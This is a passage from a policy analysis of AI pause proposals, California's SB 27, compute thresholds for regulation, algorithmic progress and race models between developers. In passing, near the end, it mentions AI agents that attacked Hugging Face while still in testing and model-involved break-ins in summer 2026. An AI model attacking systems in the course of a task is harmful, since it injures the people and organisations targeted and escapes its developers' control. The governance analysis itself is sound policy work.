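In the sequel, Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. Lifland disagrees mainly with the last point, and thinks making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. On that view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if the talks fail. Amodei's plan could be enough if alignment needs only a year or two of extra work, but a 90-day waiting period changes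 very little if alignment needs ten years.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California's legislature with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. The bill would make both a research cap and a waiting period law. It is much more ambitious than its companion bill, AB 1. Mowshowitz notes that another bill, SB 11, would go further and impose an outright moratorium. Legislative work begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

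*Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed analysis of the bill. They support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but they are frank about its flaws. The bill would apply to "very large frontier developers", defined as companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

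From 1 April 2027, such a company would have to keep its frontier research within a set percentage of its compute. It would also have to observe a waiting period for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. During that period, the company could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to materially improve its training methods.

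The waiting period starts from the company's last change to the model's weights. A company that updated a model every week would restart the wait every week, and would need to set aside an unchanged copy if it wanted to use the model for research.

Nobody can say how much SB 27 would slow development until legislators set the cap and the length of the waiting period, both of which the bill leaves blank. A cap of 60% would barely affect the company in Larsen and Dean's example, while a cap of 15% would take away three-quarters of its research compute. The waiting period could be closer to Anthropic's 14 days or to the nine months that the AI Futures Project has suggested.

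The state could also adjust the limits. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could restrict the rate of AI progress in other ways and require that a minimum share of compute be used for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes quarterly adjustments and says the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories.

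Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", buy a year or so, but they worry that it will come too late. Their median forecasts for AI that fully automates AI research range from May 2027 to later that year, and starting the cap in April 2027 would be very fast for a legislature. They also consider enforcement weak. Companies would report how they divide their compute, but until October 2028, a year and a half after the cap begins, the law would not require independent checks of those reports or give the regulator power to audit them.

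### Research with models under 10^25 FLOP

Lifland and colleagues object mainly to the compute threshold. Neither the waiting period nor the cap covers models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could move its research to smaller models.

Suppose the waiting period is six months and a company finishes training a 10^26 FLOP model in January. It cannot use that model for research until July. In the meantime, it can use an older model of the same size, or train a new one with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use it the same day. Renting the chips for the smaller run would cost about $20 million to $46 million, which is little to a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research.

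The exemption matters only if the small model is good enough. Lifland and colleagues think methods are probably improving fast enough for a new model under 10^25 FLOP to beat larger ones several months old. This is a strong claim, because the older model in the example used 11 times as much compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the small model would need more than two years of improvements to catch up.

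However, the company could close most of the gap by distilling the older model, which it may already use freely. If distillation gives the full tenfold compute saving that Pistillo and Villalobos allow for, about a month of improvements in methods would cover the rest, and the small model would be ahead after six months. AI-assisted research may also be improving methods much faster than threefold a year.

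The same 10^25 FLOP threshold also affects which companies the bill covers, because the $1 billion test counts only spending on models above it. A company could therefore escape the cap by moving enough of its research to smaller models. A large developer could also let start-ups do research with its newest models and later benefit from what they found. That research would count towards neither limit.

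Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would not burden small companies if the bill kept a spending test that counted work on models of every size. But the waiting period would apply to every minor tool a large developer trains, including simple programs that sort data. A sensible revision might exempt models that are clearly weaker than those the company is already allowed to use, though officials would then have to compare capabilities, which the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

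### Lost benefits

An effective pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a year's pause could lead to a very large number of deaths. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up valuable capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

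These drawbacks depend heavily on how the limit is designed. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would rule out new models as large as GPT-4, even for medicine. A research cap would leave companies with more compute to serve customers, so people could use existing models more while they waited for better ones. A waiting period would not delay sales of a new model, and it might encourage companies to release models to the public before using them in their own research.

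Governments might also reduce the risk without slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research lowers it to 51%; if it is 25%, the same change lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

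That is a serious challenge to research caps, but it does not apply to a long pause, because the regulator in Gan's model sets a limit from the start on how long a new capability can be delayed for any reason. The result also depends on extra safety compute producing useful knowledge at the assumed rate. If researchers mainly lack time to understand each new model, extra chips will help them less.

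### Rivals abroad

If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies may overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to be global.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about the United States acting alone. It estimates the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. An American slowdown would therefore slow China somewhat too. American companies are also far from being able to keep out state-backed spies, so China might soon steal a model they rushed to build. If they used the delay to improve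 security, the United States could end up with a larger lead.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' lead over China in months matters less than its advantage in AI compute, which is about nine to one. As AI does more of the research, whoever has more chips can run more artificial researchers and more experiments, so the United States could slow down and still recover quickly if China came close. But this advantage depends on export controls continuing to work, and American companies do not share their chips. If five companies split the American total equally, each would have less than twice the compute of a Chinese project that pooled all of China's.

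These replies support a delay of months, perhaps a year, but offer little support for a decade-long pause by one country. This is why supporters of a long pause put so much effort into treaties.

### What happens when a limit ends

A limit could also make progress more abrupt later. While it holds, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. If a government lifts the limit or a treaty collapses, developers can use all the accumulated chips and methods, which specialists call an overhang.

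Suppose a ceiling holds for three years, while the compute available for the largest run grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year. When the ceiling is lifted, developers can train with 125 times as much compute and methods 27 times as efficient, a 3,375-fold increase in effective compute that they could attempt in one run. Without the ceiling, they would have made the same increase over three years, and under Anthropic's original rule of testing at every fourfold increase, testers would have examined models at five points along the way.

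This is close to a worst case. A ceiling would give companies less reason to build huge training clusters, although they would still buy chips to serve customers. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers could not try them at full scale. A very large run would still take weeks or months, leaving some time to test the model partway through.

The size of the jump also depends on what the government limited. If it lifted a 15% cap on research, a company could move chips from customers back to research almost overnight, returning research to 64%, a little over four times as much. If it ended a 90-day waiting period, researchers would gain access to models up to 90 days newer than those they had been using. A ceiling on training runs creates by far the largest overhang of the three, and the overhang grows every year.

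To limit the overhang, MIRI proposes restricting algorithmic research as well as training, so that methods improve less while the ceiling holds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add quotas on chip production. If both measures worked perfectly, almost no overhang would remain, but the treaty would also have to control chip factories and research laboratories around the world. The AI Futures Project worries more about a jump after a long international slowdown than after a national one, which would be short. For the international case, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, so that neither side could race ahead with its stored-up chips if the agreement broke down.

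A planned end to a pause is much easier to manage than a collapse. A government could raise the compute limit fourfold at a time and require tests before each new step, spreading the 3,375-fold increase over six steps. That would work only if the government still controlled the chips and no rival abroad had already gone ahead. Even a sudden jump could be less dangerous than the same progress without a pause if researchers had used the three years to learn how to make such models safe. If they had not, the danger would come later but more suddenly than it would have without the pause.

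## How well training compute predicts danger

Every rule described so far uses training compute to pick out the models that deserve attention. Compute works as the first filter that Heim and Koessler describe only if nearly all models capable of large-scale harm are above the threshold, and the harmless models above it are few enough for the regulator to examine too.

A threshold can flag a harmless model (a false alarm) or fail to flag a dangerous one (a miss). When crossing the threshold only triggers a review, a false alarm does little harm, but a miss means that no one is required to examine the dangerous model. A regulator should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

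Nobody can calculate either error rate, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models. Researchers mostly use general ability as a stand-in for danger. Mertens and colleagues found that compute predicts general ability well among the very largest models but poorly across the field as a whole.

### Models on the wrong side of the line

Epoch AI's list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP contains some likely false alarms. One is Aramco Metabrain AI, a Saudi oil company's model, at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Three others, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video. They can produce convincing fakes, but they can't hack into a bank. GPT-4 is also on the list. It led the field in 2023 and would have deserved a review then, but it is now far behind the models that worry regulators.

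Epoch AI searched for specialised models above 10^25, including biology, audio and game-playing models, and found none that developers had disclosed. A biology model that could help someone design a pathogen would therefore probably fall below the general threshold. For this reason, Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 for biological data, but the EU has no equivalent.

General-purpose models trained with less compute than the threshold can also be very capable. DeepSeek's published figures for the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, imply 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Post-training brings the total to about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25, yet R1 came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and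 o4-mini, probably took less than 10^25 too. Anson Ho writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

California's higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, may have missed a leading model, GPT-5. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute, which would put it near 10^26 FLOP. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-5 below that figure. The two comparisons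 don't quite agree, but both put GPT-5 at or below the threshold. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

These examples show that models trained with less compute than a threshold can be capable, but not that they are dangerous. None of these small models has caused a catastrophe. The models behind the break-ins of summer 2026 were presumably trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold probably covers the models involved in the clearest incidents so far.

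### Three years of algorithmic progress

A fixed threshold may miss few dangerous models today, but it misses more every year because better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, matching a model trained today with 10^25 operations will take 10^25 / g³ operations in three years.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is the most recent paper to pool estimates, and it uses four. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that developers could match earlier performance with half the pre-training compute after about 8.4 months, which is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. The halving time is uncertain, with a 95% range from 4.5 months to 14.3.

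*The Price of Progress* (2025) offers another estimate, based on prices. It found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. Part of that fall came from competition between sellers, so the study looked separately at open models, which many companies can host. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found about a threefold improvement a year. This estimate is for running models rather than training them, but it is close to the pre-training figure.

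Threefold is a cautious rate. The table shows what it and some higher estimates would do to a threshold of 10^25.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the estimate comes from | Compute needed after three years to match a 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress*; close to the pre-training estimate | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), central estimate | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
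| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 | 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

Even at the lowest rate, the compute needed to train a model of the same ability falls 27-fold in three years. If chip prices didn't change, renting the chips to train one would then cost about $1 million to $2 million instead of tens of millions. To keep covering such models, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, not far above the 10^23 FLOP that hundreds of models had probably passed by 2025.

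The 60-fold rate can't sensibly be extended for three years. That would imply that 4.6 × 10^19 operations are enough to train a model as capable as one trained with half of GPT-4's compute. A single A100 running at full speed does that many in less than two days, and it is hard to believe that anyone will train such a model on one chip in a weekend. MIRI's method fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. The resulting rate describes how fast followers catch up soon after an ability first appears, when they can copy methods and learn from the leader's outputs. It helps estimate how long a threshold stays useful after a dangerous ability arrives, which may be months.

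Ho, of Epoch AI, acknowledges that the evidence for all these rates is poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks go out of use too quickly to show long trends. Some of the statistical models assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make one estimate, from a paper Ho worked on, as much as nine times slower. But the estimates may also be too slow, because none of them fully captures improvements in post-training.

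The rate also seems to depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared small models trained with old and new methods. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of new methods may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware over the same period. An earlier estimate for leading models was 22,000-fold. Most of the gain came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and a later change in the balance between parameters and data. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grows with scale. According to Ho, the results imply a 2.2-fold yearly improvement at 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold would drift 11-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this figure is extrapolated across five powers of ten.

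If this is right, new methods help small developers less than the headline rates of progress suggest, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated more slowly than its critics fear. But much of the recent progress may come from better data, which can also help small models.

### What legislators should count

Some ways of making a model more capable add little or nothing to its training compute. The largest is using more compute at inference. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 5% of its attempts. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, and checks each by running it, has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.95^50), without any additional training.

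Reasoning models get a similar benefit. Ho cites an estimate that ordinary training would have needed about ten times the compute to match early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that heavy use of inference might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26.

Legislators should leave customers' inference out of the compute count, because nobody knows before release how much there will be, and the total would mostly measure a model's popularity. They should instead require evaluators to give the model as much compute per task as a well-funded attacker could afford. That budget needs frequent revision, since Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Legislators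 should count the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, as the EU does in its cumulative total.

Distillation needs its own rule. A small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher", which are much better training data than raw web text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, a saving of more than thirtyfold. Pistillo and Villalobos allow for a saving of up to tenfold. Distillation doesn't normally produce abilities that the teacher lacks, so the student is less likely to have unexpected abilities if someone has already reviewed the teacher. However, the student may lack the teacher's safeguards, and its developer may be a different company in a different country.

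The EU doesn't count the teacher's compute, while Aguirre would add all of it to the student's. Under Aguirre's rule, every small chatbot that learned from a 10^26 FLOP model would count as a 10^26 FLOP model, causing many false alarms. A better rule would multiply the student's own compute by ten. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 2 × 10^25 and get a review, while one trained with 3 × 10^23 would count as 3 × 10^24 and would not get one. A fixed multiplier is crude, but a developer can apply it without knowing anything about the teacher's training, which answers Erben and colleagues' practical objection to counting the teacher's compute.

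The compute used to train reused weights should count in full, whoever trained them. The EU's rules do this, but California's law leaves out a small firm that modifies another company's large model. Even a full count reflects little of the capability that modification can add. Ho's table of estimates includes a 2023 estimate that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Ordinary fine-tuning adds only about 1% to the count, so a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be recorded at 9.1 × 10^24 but, with a fivefold gain, perform like one at 4.5 × 10^25. The modification would fall below both the EU's one-third threshold and Pistillo and Villalobos's 15%.

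A safety margin is the simplest remedy. If legislators worry about models that perform like a 10^25 FLOP model of today, and a cheap modification improves a model as much as at least a fivefold increase in training compute, the threshold should be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying all these effects together would make the margin too large, because the gains overlap with each other and with yearly algorithmic progress. A margin also requires examining more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports 19 notable models above 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and 4 above 10^25.

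### How many models will pass

Kumar and Manning mainly wanted to forecast how many models regulators will have to handle. They start from the total compute available for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. They get this rate by averaging a detailed forecast of chip supply (3.4-fold) and the historical growth in training compute (6.3-fold), giving the chip forecast three times the weight. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

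The forecast then divides each year's training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and this pattern had been fairly steady since 2017. The largest model accounts for between 5% and 50% of the year's total. The forecast draws models at random until each size class has used up its share, and repeats this process 1,000 times with different assumptions.

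The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two columns of counts are cumulative, and the last covers only models released that year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
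| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning used the method to estimate past counts, every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell within the estimated ranges. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

Epoch AI's own count of models is a somewhat better check on the forecast. The forecast was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, which implies about 34 by the middle of 2025. Epoch AI counted 33, plus 22 that were probably below the line but that it couldn't rule out. If all 22 were above it, the total would be 55, which is still within the forecast's range for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so nobody can yet check the forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 against a comparable count.

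Epoch AI's list has two models at 10^26, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 brings the count to three, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for 2025. Epoch AI forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Kumar and Manning forecast 24. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database. Both also leave out undisclosed models and don't count each modified version separately.

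The counts are uncertain. Only 9 of the 33 estimates carry Epoch AI's "high-precision" label. For many of the rest, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10^24, and it overestimated a 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP Llama 3 model about threefold. Both estimates would have wrongly placed the models above the EU's threshold. A regulator that relied on outside estimates would make the same mistakes, so it needs the developers' own figures.

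### The EU's unchanged number

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) assembled outside experts who worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on how to recognise models that might pose systemic risks. Erben and colleagues' study came out of this work. It proposed rules for counting training compute and a way for the Commission to meet its duty to update the compute threshold.

By the summer of 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states in September. It can change the number itself through a delegated act, which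 amends details of a law without reopening the whole text, and it preferred to handle the question separately from its broader effort to simplify EU digital rules.

Epoch AI's list helps explain the French interest, because it includes two models from the French developer Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would put both below it. It would do the same for all but 2 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

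In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave less priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act that summer, but the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July kept the threshold at 10^25. Enforcement began six days later with this threshold, which dates from 2023, and the Commission had not announced a new one by early December.

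Some of this delay is understandable, because technical progress gives the Commission reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. It might lower the threshold because dangerous abilities now take less training compute to produce, or raise it because the number of models above it is growing quickly. A higher threshold would save the AI Office work but miss more dangerous models.

Kumar and Manning mention another option, keeping models in scope but making the duties lighter for the less risky ones. The developer of a model well behind the leaders could, for example, file a notice and a short set of test results instead of a full risk assessment. This would ease the burden on Mistral without exempting a capable model trained with little compute.

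### Hooker's critique and California's advice

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker calls them shortsighted and likely to fail, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Ansari summarises the argument as saying that the relationship is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute need not mean more risk. Hooker also points to techniques that improve a model when it is used, after its training compute has been counted. Hooker's recommendations include adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

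Defenders of thresholds agree with critics on most of the facts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that regulators also need capability tests and monitoring after release, and Erben and colleagues expect the threshold to change. Defenders argue that a threshold can be a useful first filter without tracking risk closely, because later evaluations will correct its false alarms.

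That answer works well for false alarms but much less well for misses, because a model below the threshold does not trigger an evaluation. Misses stay rare only if someone updates the threshold, and the EU has not updated its own in three years. Hooker's argument is therefore strongest against a threshold that is written into law and never updated. It is weaker against one that only requires developers of the very largest models to notify a regulator, because compute is a better guide to the danger of those models.

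The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), written by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, advised legislators not to rely on compute alone. It described compute as the most attractive cost-based measure, but said it worked best when combined with other measures, such as a model's measured abilities or its effects after release.

Heim and Koessler would probably agree, but most of the other measures are unavailable before training, so the group's advice suits duties that apply at or after release better than it suits early notice.

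The number of false alarms and misses also depends on how a law combines its measures. SB 53 joins its compute and revenue conditions with "and", which means fewer false alarms but more misses. The EU in effect uses "or", because the Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold. This reduces misses if the Commission notices those models. For a rule that only starts a review, "or" is usually better.

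### Relative thresholds, capability tests and spending rules

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator might identify the largest model every three months and require extra reporting from anyone who trains a model with at least a tenth of its compute. This threshold would consistently cover about 15 new models a year, while a fixed threshold would cover a growing number each year.

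However, misses would grow faster under a relative threshold than under a fixed one. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the relative threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, low enough to catch a dangerous ability that currently needs 10^26. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year and methods improve threefold, the threshold will rise to 2.5 × 10^26 while the ability will need only 3.3 × 10^25, so a model could have it without triggering a review. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would go on catching the ability for about two years. A relative threshold makes sense if the main worry is new abilities, which will probably appear first in the largest models, but it is a poor choice for a known ability, such as help with making a pathogen, that stays dangerous however far the leading models advance.

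*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by ability instead of compute, as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 whatever their training compute. However, a model still falls outside it after a year or so, and a regulator can apply it only once the model is finished and its performance can be measured.

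In principle, direct tests for dangerous capabilities are best at avoiding both false alarms and missed dangers. A good test would clear Aramco's model and catch a small model that could write attacks on software. In practice, Anthropic's experience with biology tests shows that results may be inconclusive. A test with too small an inference budget will also miss capabilities that a determined attacker could draw out of the model. Thorough tests are too slow to run on every model, but quick automated benchmarks could help regulators choose which released models to test. These benchmarks would catch some of the small models that a compute threshold misses, though they are easier to game.

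Rules that apply to a company based on its spending avoid the counting problem almost entirely. If a company distils a large model into a small one, or moves its effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning, its research budget still includes that work. Brundage and colleagues add that harm can arise from a model a company never releases, which is another reason to look at the company as a whole. Requiring a separate review for each of a large developer's minor models would cause false alarms, but duties concerning the company's security and its most capable systems would cause far fewer.

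Spending and compute thresholds would currently cover roughly the same developers. A 10^25 FLOP training run costs $22 million to $51 million, and final runs take about 10% to 23% of a company's research compute, according to Denain and Wu's figures. A company that trains one such model a year therefore probably spends $100 million to $500 million a year on research compute, above the $100 million a year that would trigger AB 1's strongest duties.

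The California expert group was sceptical of general measures of company size, which can include a large firm that does little AI work and miss a small one with a strong model. AB 1 and SB 27 address the first problem by counting only spending on frontier AI research. The second problem will get worse because the money needed to train a model of a given capability is falling, slightly faster than the compute needed. With methods improving threefold a year and hardware about 1.3-fold, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.7 million in three years.

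Rules based on a developer's spending are weakest against a small group that takes published weights and improves them on a few rented chips. A threshold that includes the compute used to train the original weights would at least legally cover such a group, though the regulator might never find out about the group. For large developers, a legislature could use spending to decide which companies must give it information, and compute to decide when they must give notice of a particular training run. Capability tests would then determine what safeguards the model needs.

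## How a threshold changes the incentives of competing developers

A compute threshold would miss some dangerous models even if developers did not change their training in response to it. But because developers compete and know the threshold in advance, it can also affect what they train.

### Target, ceiling or stopping point

Developers will probably hurry to cross a published threshold if crossing it brings a reward or if waiting would make crossing more expensive. For example, a law that exempts models trained before it takes effect gives every developer a reason to finish a large run early. Investors could create a similar incentive if they treated a 10^26 FLOP training run as proof that a company was among the leaders.

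Developers can also respond to a threshold by keeping their training runs just below it. They have reason to do this only if crossing the threshold is burdensome, the authorities are likely to notice, and a slightly smaller model is nearly as good. The last condition usually holds for a developer close to the threshold. Mertens and colleagues estimate that using 10% less training compute would lower a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro to about 49%. But a developer who had planned a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut it by 80% to stay under 10^26, and a score of 50% would fall to about 37%. A threshold far below the largest runs therefore shouldn't hold back the leading developers unless crossing it is very burdensome.

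Developers who would all rather slow down, but only together, could use a compute threshold as a shared stopping point. Some say they are in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A shared stopping point works only if each developer prefers mutual restraint to a race, can soon tell when a rival goes past it, and can respond. A round number helps because developers can agree on it without agreeing on how dangerous their models are.

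### The race to the precipice

A threshold's effect on incentives depends heavily on what developers know about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

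A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but when *μ* is small, a weak team can win by taking fewer safety precautions.

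Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens in 1 race out of *n* if there are *n* teams. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, the two effects balance:

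s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three cases, and its last three columns give the chance of disaster.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
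| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

More surprisingly, the race is safest when capabilities are unknown. When everyone knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. That is worthwhile only if *s* − *Δ* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *s*, the runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *Δ*/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. At *e* = 1, this limit falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as the lead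 shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1.

### Reports that a rival has crossed

Developers can learn how close the race is from public reports that a rival has crossed a threshold. If two companies announce within weeks of each other that they have passed 10^26 FLOP, the leader learns that its lead is small and has a reason to cut back on safety. If the reports show that nobody else is near, the leader can take more care on safety.

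Developers already have a fair idea of their own capability, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table. Publicity makes things worse in the first case, hardly matters in the second and helps in the third, where enmity is lower, so this isn't a general case for secrecy.

Reports may also affect companies that have fallen behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. People in a laboratory game have much less at stake than a company does, but the result suggests that news of a rival crossing the threshold could push companies that are behind to hurry.

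A regulator could avoid some of this by requiring early notice and keeping it confidential until the model's release. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

The model fits present-day developers badly in several respects. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others, so mutual restraint can't develop. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a more careful developer might lose little time. Finally, the model treats capability as a matter of luck, whereas a company buys its training compute and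 can order more chips when a rival crosses the threshold.

### How rivals can hold each other back

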